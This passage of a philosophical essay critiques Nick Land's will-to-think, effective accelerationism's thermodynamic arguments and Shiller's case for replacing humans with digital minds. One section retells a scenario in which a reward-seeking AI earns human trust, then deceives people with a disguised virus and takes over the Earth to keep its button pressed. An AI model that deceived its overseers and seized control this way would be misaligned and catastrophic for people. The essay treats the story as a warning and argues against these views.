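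Jessica Taylor, who once worked at the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this argument in a mostly sympathetic review of Land's collection, *Book review* (jessicata, 2024). Taylor doesn't think the argument rules out a paperclip maximizer, and sees no good reason to doubt that something very close to one is possible in theory. But Taylor thinks it would be hard to build a stable one on purpose, because that would require reliably separating a machine's final goals from its instrumental ones.

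Land calls his alternative a "diagonal". As Book Summaries explains, the name comes partly from the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinitely long decimal between 0 and 1. Given any such list, Cantor builds a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so the new decimal can't be anywhere on the list. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, and Land wants to show that this picture also leaves something out. His candidate is the will-to-think, which is both a desire and a form of intelligence.

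The comparison with Cantor fails because his number is constructed to differ from every entry on the list, whereas a desire to think better already has a place on Bostrom's graph. "Become more intelligent" is a possible final goal, and agents of many levels of intelligence could have it. To show that the graph is wrong, Land would have to show that highly intelligent agents can't have any other final goal. Taylor rejects both views and prefers a compromise between them, later named the obliqueness thesis.

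### Gandhi and two kinds of pill

The will-to-think is easiest to understand through a thought experiment that Land adapted. In the original, which Book Summaries attributes to Yudkowsky, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to be killed and knows that he would probably kill people if he took it.

Like Omohundro's chess robot, Gandhi judges the change by the goals he has now. The example doesn't show that his goals are good, since a committed murderer could use the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would make him gentle.

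In "Will-to-Think", Land complains that the original Gandhi thought experiment is "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought", because Gandhi can see in advance exactly how the pill would change him. Land's pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence. It might also change what he wants, perhaps radically, and he can't work out how without the intelligence the pill would give him. Land calls wanting to take this pill the will-to-think. He asks whether people trust anything more than intelligence when working out what they should do.

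Land's version of the Gandhi example does show, as the original does not, that an agent may have to choose between becoming more intelligent and preserving its goals, even though both are useful for almost any goal. If Gandhi refuses every change that might affect his values, he gives up abilities that could help him prevent violence.

Gandhi could have reason to take the pill even without the will-to-think. Suppose he expects to save 1,000 lives as he is, and 10,000 with the pill if he remains committed to nonviolence. If the worst outcome is that he stops caring and saves nobody, the pill is worth taking as long as he has more than a 10% chance of remaining committed. If he might instead become a brilliant killer who takes 10,000 lives, he needs a chance above 55%. In both cases he decides by counting lives, so he treats intelligence as a means of saving them, whereas a Gandhi with Land's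 will-to-think would take the pill whatever the odds.

Land could object that Gandhi can't know the odds, since nobody can foresee what the pill will do to him, but not knowing the odds isn't a reason to take it. Gandhi could also look for a third option, although Land calls the dilemma "Boolean", with only yes and no as answers. He could ask for a smaller dose, watch what happens to someone else who takes the pill, or look for a way to become more intelligent that puts his values at less risk. He could also spend a few years working out which changes to his values would be improvements.

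Taylor would take the pill. The main reason given in the review is that thinking generally changes people's conception of their values, and that values someone has thought about are better than those they haven't. On this view, the pill is just an extreme version of ordinary reflection.

The best case for Land's side is the example of a slave owner's son who refuses to read abolitionists because they might change his values. Those values don't deserve protection, and he should read the abolitionists even though their books are dangerous by his current standards.

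But reading is quite different from swallowing the pill, because the son meets the abolitionists' arguments one at a time and can test each against other things he believes and cares about. He already knows what it is to suffer and to love his family, and the books give him reasons to extend that concern to people he has ignored. The pill could give Gandhi values with no such connection to anything he cares about now. Intelligence also isn't the obvious explanation for the son's improvement, since many clever people defended slavery.

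Defenders of Land sometimes argue that early humans couldn't have understood democracy or modern mathematics, and that people today are glad their ancestors didn't stop the growth of intelligence to protect the values of the time. But people today judge that history by the values it gave them, and a paperclip maximizer would also approve of its own history for the same reason.

### Does arguing against thought defeat itself?

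Land claims that nobody can argue for putting any value above thought, because offering reasons already relies on thought. "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding", he writes of the will-to-think. Someone who refuses to think about the question avoids contradicting themselves but has no argument to offer.

Land is partly right. A person who argues carefully that careful argument is worthless undermines their own case, because if they are right, nobody should pay attention to their argument. Land can fairly say that people who want to settle what matters must trust reasoning at least enough to do so.

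To get further, Land needs to move from trusting thought to wanting it above all else. A jury relies on evidence to decide whether someone is guilty, but that doesn't make collecting evidence the purpose of a criminal court. Similarly, a mother can think hard about what matters and conclude that her son's life matters more than how much thinking goes on in the universe. She doesn't contradict herself by using thought to reach that conclusion, because she hasn't concluded that thought is worthless.

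Land asks whether anything is more trustworthy than intelligence "as a guide to doing 'the right thing'". Someone can answer that nothing is and still believe that the right thing is to prevent suffering or keep a promise, so trusting intelligence as a guide does not require treating it as an end in itself.

Land might reply that this separates thought and desire too neatly. As he puts it, "A will-to-think is an orientation of desire", and nobody thinks for long without wanting to. He also connects the orthogonality thesis with Hume's remark that reason "is, and ought only to be" the slave of the passions. According to Book Summaries, he used the second half of the remark in the seminar. If reason can't tell anyone what they ought to do, it seems odd for Hume to say what reason ought to be. But Hume can answer that his "ought" expresses a passion of his own. Thinking does take some desire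 to think, but a person can want to think in order to raise a child well or cure a disease. The fact that someone is thinking doesn't show which of these desires, if any, guides them.

The mother who reasons about what matters relies on her own judgement, and perhaps on that of people she can question, but this doesn't commit her to accepting the verdict of every mind more intelligent than hers. Intelligence is a good guide to the right thing only in an agent that is trying to find it. A litigant, for example, would be foolish to follow the advice of the opposing side's lawyer, even if that lawyer is the cleverest person in the courtroom.

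Land counts every objection as another act of reliance on thought, so no objection could count against his position. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks positions made immune to reasons in this way. When argument runs out, Land turns to prediction. He expects people and machines that put thought first to beat those that don't, and in 2026 one of his defenders rebuilt the whole case around selection. Taylor agrees that thinkers have an advantage but suspects that a habit of open and careful truth-seeking could leave them less ready for a fight. Even if Land is right about who will win, that doesn't show that the losers were wrong about what matters.

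### Pythia and other people's problems

Land hopes for a superior mind, which he calls Pythia after the priestess who delivered the oracle at Delphi. He argues that a better mind would solve any problem better, so whatever people consistently want, they should want the better mind first. He ends "Will-to-Think" with the words "what we really want, is Pythia".

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the route does go through Pythia. Someone who has to pass through an airport to visit their sister doesn't really want the airport. If a better mind is the best means to everything people want, it is extremely valuable as a means, but the value of everything else is unchanged.

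The claim that Pythia would solve people's problems better also assumes that she would see them as problems. A child's illness is a problem because the child is suffering and the parents want her to recover. A mind that saw only an interesting arrangement of cells in the illness would have no problem to solve. An optimizer that takes on problems as people understand them, or at least cares about what makes them problems, is already bound to human values to some degree.

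In "Pythia Unbound," Land unintentionally provides an illustration when he discusses a scenario in which people build an AI to answer questions and reward it by pressing a button. The AI gives helpful answers until people trust it. When they ask it to cure a rare disease, it supplies the genetic design for a virus that looks helpful but is really a tiny machine under the AI's control. The AI uses the virus to turn the Earth into equipment for pressing the button billions of times a second and defending the button against every threat, even the eventual expansion of the Sun.

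AI safety researchers tell stories like this as warnings. Land sides with the machine, but urges it to forget the button and turn the solar system into machinery for thinking. It's hard to see why it would take his advice. In the story, the machine became more intelligent and seized control because that was the best way to get the button pressed. If it works as described, it has as little reason to give up the button as Gandhi has to take the murder pill. The machine's superior intelligence also did nothing for the patients, who still have their disease or are dead.

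Land can answer that superior minds sometimes show people that they were trying to solve the wrong problem. Villagers who ask how to appease the storm god need to learn about weather, not find a better sacrifice. That's true, and it's a good reason not to make a machine take every request literally. But the villagers wanted to appease the god so that their crops and families would survive the storm, and learning about weather helps with that. If Pythia let the village starve and explained that survival had been the wrong problem, the villagers would have lost something that no amount of additional knowledge on Pythia's part would make up for.

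### What survives in Taylor's version

Taylor thinks Land refutes the common idea that people have a definite set of values and that intelligence should simply serve it. On this account, most human values don't yet apply to much of the universe. Asking how a rabbit would feel about distant stars being turned into computers is pointless, because a rabbit can't represent the question. People can represent more than rabbits can, but not enough to have settled preferences about everything a superintelligence might do. They can form such preferences only by thinking, and their values will change as they do. Freezing their present, unexamined values into a powerful optimizer would be "manifestly stupid".

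This objection is strong against one kind of binding but much weaker against building an optimizer that helps people reflect, or that acts on the values they would hold after reflection. Taylor recognises this alternative, usually called friendly AI, but considers it very difficult to achieve. The review also allows for other values within the will-to-think. For instance, someone who admits to wanting friends may think more clearly than someone who pretends to care only about truth.

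The review also claims, more surprisingly, that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would agree on most things for the next million years or so. Either one would turn much of the Earth into computers, replace biological life with simulations or tiny machines, harvest more of the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about whether the probes should eventually build something like a human utopia or enormous structures of paperclips. Taylor calls this a dispute over "luxury consumerism" in the distant future.

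For anyone living on Earth, the disagreement would start much sooner. Both AIs may want to convert the planet as quickly as possible, but a friendly AI would at least care whether people survived their conversion into simulations, and probably whether they had agreed to it, while a paperclip maximizer would care about neither.

Taylor also suggests that humanity's influence on the far future could resemble the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because of how typing developed and not because it's the most efficient layout. Superintelligent machines might keep using human languages or network protocols for the same reason, but people who want their values to matter hope for more influence than that.

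### The premises Land needs

Land argues for his conclusion from nature and from thought, and he needs different premises for each.

The argument from nature requires that every final value began as an instrumental one, which is plausible. It also requires that a value with this origin has no authority of its own, which is much harder to defend. Intelligence has the same origin, so Land must make an exception for it. He could base the exception on how widely useful intelligence is, but then he has to explain why the most useful thing should also be the most valuable.

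Land can safely assume, in his argument from thought, that people must rely on reason to decide what matters. He must then show that relying on reason commits them to wanting more of it above all else, and that trust in one's own reasoning should extend to any mind that reasons better. Without these premises, a person can follow reason and still conclude that they should care about other people.

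Even if both arguments worked, Land would need to show that unbound machines would value intelligence for its own sake. If the orthogonality thesis is true, some of them could instead pursue paperclips or button presses with enormous skill. Someone who accepted that possibility and still wanted Pythia would have to build the will-to-think into the machine and make sure it stayed there, which would bind the optimizer to a value that at least one human holds.

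## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

Land bases his argument on what thinking commits people to, whereas effective accelerationists appeal to physics. They share his view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and credit him with it. Their founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in July 2022 on the blog of Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before founding the computing company Extropic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), he says he wrote the movement's manifesto with a co-founder known only as bayeslord.

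### From hot matter to the "will of the universe"

The founding text of e/acc starts with the origin of life. It argues that when matter has a source of energy, it rearranges itself to extract that energy and to preserve and copy its own structure. This idea, called dissipative adaptation, comes from the physicist Jeremy England. The text concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and it rises when that energy ends up as waste heat.

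They then apply the same idea at larger scales, arguing that life copies itself because more copies burn more free energy, and that intelligence helps living things find that energy. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and say markets direct resources to those useful to civilisation. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation become larger, smarter and better at capturing energy.

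Effective accelerationism has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some of its proponents, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and think intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. This position doesn't call for human extinction, but it gives no reason to preserve humanity.

Verdon has since both sharpened and softened this position. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his boast that "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he summed up his message as "accelerate or die". He also called free energy capture a better measure of progress than pleasure and pain, and said suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics.

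But he also told Manifold that "it doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind". He thinks biology is underexplored, hopes AI will help people live longer and become more intelligent, and wants humans and machines to live in symbiosis, with neither a parasite on the other. He still expects some machines to be "completely unanchored from humans", and says he is at peace with that.

### England's inequality

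The physics concerns processes that hardly ever run backwards. One bacterium readily becomes two, but nobody sees a bacterium turn back into the food it was made from. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, works out how much entropy such a one-way process has to produce. He starts from an earlier result about single microscopic paths: the more heat a path releases, the less likely the same path is to happen in reverse. Averaging over all the paths between two observable conditions, I and II, he gets:

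β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] + ΔS ≥ 0

- I and II could be "one bacterium in broth" and "two bacteria in broth". Each covers a vast number of arrangements of atoms.
- π(I→II) is the probability that a system prepared in I is in II after a given time. π(II→I) is the probability that it is back in I after the same time has passed again.
- ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released into the surroundings on the way from I to II.
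- β is 1 divided by the temperature of the surroundings, measured in units of energy. This makes β⟨ΔQ⟩ the entropy that the surroundings gain.
- ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy.

If the change is as likely to reverse as to happen, the logarithm is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary second law of thermodynamics, that total entropy does not fall on average. If reversal is a million times less likely than the change itself, the logarithm is about −13.8, so the other two terms must add up to at least about 13.8.

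England then considers a population of replicators that grows as n(t) = n(0)e^((g − δ)t). Here g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy reverts to the exact ingredients it came from. In a very short time dt, a replicator makes a copy with probability g dt, and a new copy reverts with probability δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves:

βΔq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

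Δq is the heat released in making one copy, and Δs is the change in internal entropy. If Δs is zero, a replicator that copies itself 100 times as fast as it reverts must produce at least about 4.6 units of entropy per copy, because ln 100 is about 4.6. With twice as much, it could copy itself up to 10,000 times as fast as it reverts. The maximum rate of growth therefore rises exponentially with heat, but a replicator can release a lot of heat and still grow slowly.

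England estimates that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat for its growth rate. He adds that thermodynamics might allow it to grow much faster while releasing the same amount of heat. Other factors probably limit its growth, such as the speed of the slowest chemical reactions involved.

Even the bound on growth needs a large qualification. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, uses the same framework but rejects the usual reading of the replicator result. A dead bacterium decays into waste rather than back into sugar and oxygen, so its decay is a different process from its growth, and thermodynamics sets no general relationship between the speeds of two separate processes. If replicators mostly fell apart directly into their ingredients, they would also mostly form directly from those ingredients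 without a parent, so they wouldn't really be replicators.

Kolchinsky also applies the formula using the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. This gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, while England estimates that a division really produces about 330 billion. The minimum is so far below this estimate that biologists can learn almost nothing from it.

The defensible claim is narrower than the usual reading. A change that rarely reverses must produce entropy, and when copying and reverting are opposite directions of the same process, the heat released limits how much faster copying can be than reverting.

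### What the physics leaves open

The inequality sets a minimum for dissipation, so it doesn't imply that systems maximise it. An electric heater can exceed the minimum enormously without copying anything. The inequality also doesn't imply that intelligence must rise, since nothing in the formula represents intelligence. England points out that a replicator can raise its maximum growth rate by being simpler or less durable. He estimates that a self-copying RNA molecule needs to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole to double every hour, while more durable DNA would need 16, which is more than the reaction supplies. Kolchinsky's objection affects these figures too, but if they are right, they favour less durable replicators, which is not what e/acc has in mind.

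Dissipative adaptation is closer to what e/acc needs. In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) describes the proposed mechanism, in which an outside energy source, such as light, drives a collection of particles. Some arrangements of the particles absorb more energy than others, and this energy can push them over a barrier into a new arrangement. They then lose the energy as heat, so they can't easily go back. After many such steps, the structure looks well adapted to its energy source.

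The idea remains somewhat controversial, according to Marsh. A path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. England and two colleagues simulated a toy chemical system in which absorbing energy drove lasting change, but the system ended in states that absorbed less energy than the earlier ones.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, examines a later equation of England's that compares the probabilities of two outcomes. Average dissipation is only one of the equation's four terms. The others are how close each outcome is to equilibrium, how easily it could reverse, and how much dissipation varies between the paths leading to it. These depend on the details of the system, and nobody can calculate them for something as complicated as a planet.

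Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. That's true, but sunlight that doesn't hit a leaf warms the soil, so it ends up as heat with or without life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does and has no life. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so England's theory of driven systems doesn't apply to it. If the goal were simply to produce entropy, throwing a bacterium's food into a black hole would produce far more than letting the bacterium eat it.

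### Certain outcomes and likely ones

Even if physics did favour larger and smarter civilisations, that would not show that people need to help the process along. Verdon told Manifold that progress is inevitable and that "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". If he is right, nobody needs to accelerate progress or decide whether to support it, and people who want to slow AI down are wasting their time but doing no harm to progress.

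But Verdon does think they could do harm. In the same interview he describes a future in which they create a world government that stifles technology, and an asteroid then wipes out a civilisation that lacks the technology to deflect it. That could happen only if progress on Earth is not inevitable. He might mean that progress is inevitable somewhere in the universe, but that would be little help in deciding what to do on Earth.

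He was more careful on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said the future will be better "statistically, and we can make it so". On this version, physics makes a better future likely, but the outcome depends partly on people. However, the likelihood of an outcome is not a reason to want it. Thermodynamics favours rust, for example, but people paint bridges to prevent it. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to return its nutrients to the soil. To get from what is likely to what people should do, e/acc has to cross the gap between "is" and "ought" that Hume described.

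"Accelerate or die" is a better argument because people already want to survive, so they have reason to know what survival requires. Thermodynamics doesn't settle whether competition eliminates everyone who moves slowly. Even if competition does, the advice depends on what someone wants to see survive.

Verdon recognises this difficulty. He told Manifold that a lineage that never changes will eventually die out, while one that changes very quickly loses its connection to what it was. People who want their grandchildren to have a future would lose that future if their lineage died out, but also if they handed the world to machines that share nothing with their grandchildren.

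### Growth that serves civilisation

The most promising way to repair the argument is to value growth for what it does for civilisation. The founding text hints at this when it refers to converting free energy to "utility". Verdon's examples are easy to sympathise with: longer lives, cures for disease, nuclear fusion and protection from asteroids. All of these take energy, and a civilisation with very little energy can do little for anyone.

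The problem is the meaning of "utility". If it means whatever helps civilisation grow, then growth is good because it leads to more growth, and the repair adds nothing. If it means long and healthy lives, then those are the standard and energy is a means to them. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they capture. Two civilisations that capture the same amount would rank equally even if one spent it on hospitals and the other on calculating the digits of pi, so anyone who prefers the first is using another standard.

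Verdon's own work also suggests that he values thinking more than the use of energy. He left quantum computing to build more energy-efficient AI, and he admires the human brain because it runs on 20 watts. Even if efficiency frees up energy for further growth, as he can argue, admiring a brain for how much thinking it does per watt still treats thinking as the achievement and energy as something to use sparingly.

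In a deeper reply, he described pleasure and pain to Manifold as noisy estimates of whether a living thing will persist, and asked why people don't measure persistence directly. Pain often does warn of danger, but a doctor who gives morphine to a dying man relieves his pain because it is bad for him. The man will die either way, so the doctor isn't correcting a faulty estimate. Persistence also doesn't become the thing that matters because physicists can measure it, since they can measure weight too.

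Verdon, too, cares about more than persistence. When Hsu asked him on Manifold to describe a future in which opponents of acceleration win, he imagined a central AI that manipulates everyone into consenting to its rule, and said "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". He expects such a regime to stagnate, but he also says it would be no way to live. This second objection is a judgement about what makes a life worth having, and most people who want AI to respect human values would agree with it.

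### Why growth would require unbound machines

None of this explains why optimizers should be unbound, since a machine that cared about people could also build solar power stations in space. The e/acc writers come closest to an explanation when they attack central control. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their summary, it says that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that suppressing variety makes a civilisation less adaptable. They add that regulators rely on simple models of a system too complicated to control.

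This is a respectable argument for letting many people experiment, and it doesn't depend on England's physics. But fitness here means success at reproducing, so a population can quickly adapt towards something nobody wants. Machines can also differ in many ways while all refusing to kill people.

Hsu gave Verdon a similar reply, suggesting that his opponents would accept as much variance as possible so long as they could reduce the risk of a disaster for humans. Verdon answered on Manifold that this trade isn't possible, because breakthroughs also come from the unpredictable extremes. He is right that some rules would prevent good surprises along with bad ones. But medical regulators keep many dangerous drugs off the market without ending the discovery of new drugs. Verdon would need to show that with AI, unlike with drugs, no safeguard could remove much of the danger without removing most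 of the benefit.

The thermodynamic case therefore depends on four claims. The first is that physics favours civilisations that capture more energy, which England's inequality doesn't establish. The second is that human effort can still affect the outcome. The third is that what physics favours is worth wanting, and the best available reasons for this are benefits to people or to other minds that can benefit. The fourth is that machines not bound to human values would deliver those benefits better than machines built to care about them. The founding text's one reassurance about the resulting minds is that competition would weed out unconscious ones, which is also a prediction about what wins.

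## Replacing humans with minds that live better lives

If growth is worth wanting because it benefits people or other minds, an argument about the future could start from those benefits and leave out physics. If what matters is how well lives go, and machines could live better lives than humans, then it might be better for the machines to have the world's resources. Derek Shiller accepts this in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for them.

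### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out humanity's faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped human ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. Designers would have no reason to copy the frailty, cruelty and desire for unattainable things that resulted.

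His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are. The last clause is essential because the humans who would otherwise have lived would not exist in the artificial future, so it would not make any of them better off.

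Shiller defends this premise by comparing it with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which most people already accept. That principle forbids people to improve their own well-being if doing so would lower the well-being of future generations by far more, again even if it changes who those generations are. His example is climate change. Most people alive in 2200 will owe their existence partly to today's policies, because different policies would lead different couples to have children at different times. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that a hotter planet left them worse off than they would have been. Most people still think it would be wrong to heat the planet for economic gain.

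One might reply that we must not make people worse off but don't have to make them better off. But in the climate case, no particular person ends up worse off. Shiller infers that the rule must forbid choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, and so must require choosing the one with more. He adds that nearly every policy with large effects on the far future will do some harm, so hardly any would be permissible if benefits couldn't make up for harms.

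Someone could accept his climate verdict and still resist replacing humans by holding that each generation owes the next, whoever they turn out to be, the conditions for a decent life. Wrecking the climate violates that duty, but having ordinary children in a healthy world doesn't, even if artificial beings could have lived better. A drawback of this view is that it doesn't condemn a generation that squanders what would have made its descendants' lives superb and leaves them merely good, though many people will find that easier to accept than extinction.

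Shiller also draws a parallel with procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices in mind. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would live better, and he considers it morally irrelevant that the child is made of silicon. He also relies on his own principle because the benefits of replacement would continue through every later generation.

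These premises lead him to the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which is that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and devote the resources to them. In a footnote, he adds that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

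Shiller suggests that each generation could have fewer biological children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Nobody would have to commit suicide, and he doesn't defend forcing replacement on people who object. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong, since a right to reproductive autonomy might entitle anyone to have natural children.

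As long as people keep that right, though, humanity will go extinct only if almost everyone declines to use it. A few communities with large families could keep the species going indefinitely. Without coercion, the more likely result is a small human population living among a great many artificial beings.

### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human lives depth, because a life without obstacles leaves little to achieve. He agrees that obstacles can be valuable but doubts that humans happen to have the right number of them. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that the children will find financial stability more meaningful later. And if some imperfections do improve a life, designers can include those and leave out harmful ones such as cancer.

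Someone might also suggest improving humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, because evolution didn't produce bodies that are easy to repair, and human traits depend on complex interactions between genes and environment. This is a guess about engineering and could be wrong. His stronger reply is that even a perfected human body would need food and space, and the same resources might support many artificial creatures.

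The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designers could create beings far more varied than humans, who share most of their psychology, and that humanity has been terrible for the diversity of nature. He also questions whether creating people with worse lives for the sake of variety would be fair. He concedes that a token number of humans could remain in small communities. This is a sensible compromise, but it means he no longer argues for complete human extinction, the most startling part of his thesis.

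Shiller recognises that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject its premises, and he sees three natural ways to do so. First, they could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that anyone could know they had succeeded. He considers this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge, but warns that it does not answer the moral question and that a better understanding of minds could remove the doubt. Second, they could maintain that humanity has irreplaceable value, in which case its continuation might matter for its own sake. He thinks that appealing to humanity's naturalness would be ad hoc. Third, they could deny that people owe much to future generations, a view he calls extreme. The duty to provide a decent life is a more moderate version of this reply.

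### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

The worry that beings with better lives could replace humans is older than the debate about AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare, seems to require sacrificing everyone to such beings. Nozick considered this a problem for the theory.

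Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could one day build something similar. They call it a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways a digital mind might become one, several of which need no exotic technology beyond the minds themselves. Software is quick to copy, so digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. They would need electricity and hardware but no farmland. Because computer chips operate millions of times faster than neurons fire, a digital mind might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

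Its pleasures might be stronger too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that natural selection favored a capacity for extreme pain more than one for extreme pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal makes nearly as much difference. Designers wouldn't be limited by that history and might create pleasures as intense as the worst pain.

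Other ways of creating minds with better lives depend on what well-being is. If it means getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind that wants only for a particular red button to be pressed at least once, and then press it. Few people would give up a human life to satisfy that wish. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories exclude unreasonable preferences, but they think designers could also create minds that want friendship or knowledge and can get them very easily.

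*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* usefully objects that the original paper appears to conflate two kinds of advantage. One digital mind might benefit more than a human from the same resources, as Nozick's utility monster would, or a large population of digital minds, created by rapid copying, might collectively outweigh humans.

It is easier to believe that there will be a great many digital minds than that individual ones will have a vastly greater capacity for welfare than humans. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked what share of digital welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for it, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common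 was zero. Some respondents thought developers would have little commercial reason to build such minds. Others questioned whether "1,000 times" means anything when applied to welfare.

Even fairly ordinary digital minds, in large numbers, would cause problems for people who aren't utilitarians. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds could copy themselves freely and had the same claim to a universal basic income as humans, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live on. Equal voting rights would give digital minds political control. To avoid these outcomes, people would have to treat digital minds unequally or restrict their reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom think restrictions could be fair, since human societies would presumably limit reproduction too if anyone could make a baby every few minutes out of garden debris.

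### How much is lost by sharing

Suppose a world has 100 units of resources. A human needs 10 units and has a welfare of 5, while a digital mind needs 1 unit and has a welfare of 8. The world can support ten humans, with a total welfare of 50, or a hundred digital minds, with a total of 800. The digital world is 16 times as good by this measure. Most of the advantage comes from digital minds needing fewer resources, which accounts for a factor of 10, while their better lives account for a factor of only 1.6.

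Reserving 10 units for one human would leave 90 for digital minds, with a total welfare of 720. The human would add 5, bringing the total to 725. Full replacement would increase total welfare by 750, and this division would achieve 675 of that increase, or 90%.

Only someone who insists on the highest possible total welfare has to replace the last human. Giving extra weight to the worse off wouldn't necessarily save that person. If each life counts for the square root of its welfare, the human contributes about 2.2, while the ten digital minds who could use the same resources contribute about 28. Replacing the last human has the same effect on welfare as replacing the first, since each replacement gives up 5 units to gain 80, but it also ends humanity. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is a loss beyond the welfare of one more person has a reason to stop after nine replacements.

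Shulman and Bostrom make the same point by comparing three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian should consider the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as the first, because a civilisation of digital minds could be so rich that 0.01% of its wealth would far exceed what humans have today. Since nobody knows which moral theory is correct, it seems foolish to risk either extreme for such small gains.

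Shulman and Bostrom also discuss the view that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and people have a duty not to create them if existing people would suffer. But it also implies that people have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of generations not yet born. They think a weaker version, which gives existing people some extra weight, will appeal to more people. This version could also justify reserving a share for existing people.

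The arrangement would be hard to sustain if digital minds far outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve it and who pass this commitment on to the minds they design. They recognise that engineering someone's preferences in advance may seem sinister, and many people would object to doing it to a child. But a programmer has no natural default and must give the machine some preferences. Designing minds to respect humanity's share would be a form of binding, even if those minds otherwise ran their own affairs.

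### What doubt about consciousness does to the sums

In the example, we assumed that the digital minds are conscious. Suppose instead that they are conscious only with some probability, and that their welfare is zero if they aren't. The table gives the expected total welfare, which is the average of the total welfare in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

| Chance that the digital minds are conscious | Ten humans | Five humans, 50 digital minds | One human, 90 digital minds | 100 digital minds |
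|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 425 | 725 | 800 |
| 50% | 50 | 225 | 365 | 400 |
| 10% | 50 | 65 | 77 | 80 |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 41 | 40 |

The digital world has higher expected welfare whenever the probability that digital minds are conscious exceeds 6.25%, or one in sixteen, because they are sixteen times as efficient. At 10%, someone who maximises expected welfare would replace everyone despite a 90% chance of ending up with no welfare. Building more machines of the same design doesn't reduce this risk, because they are probably either all conscious or all not. Keeping five humans lowers expected welfare from 80 to 65 but guarantees at least 25.

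It's hard to know what probability to use. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and 50% that someone will have created one by 2050. The survey probably attracted people who take the idea seriously, and someone can believe that some computer could be conscious without believing that a particular one is.

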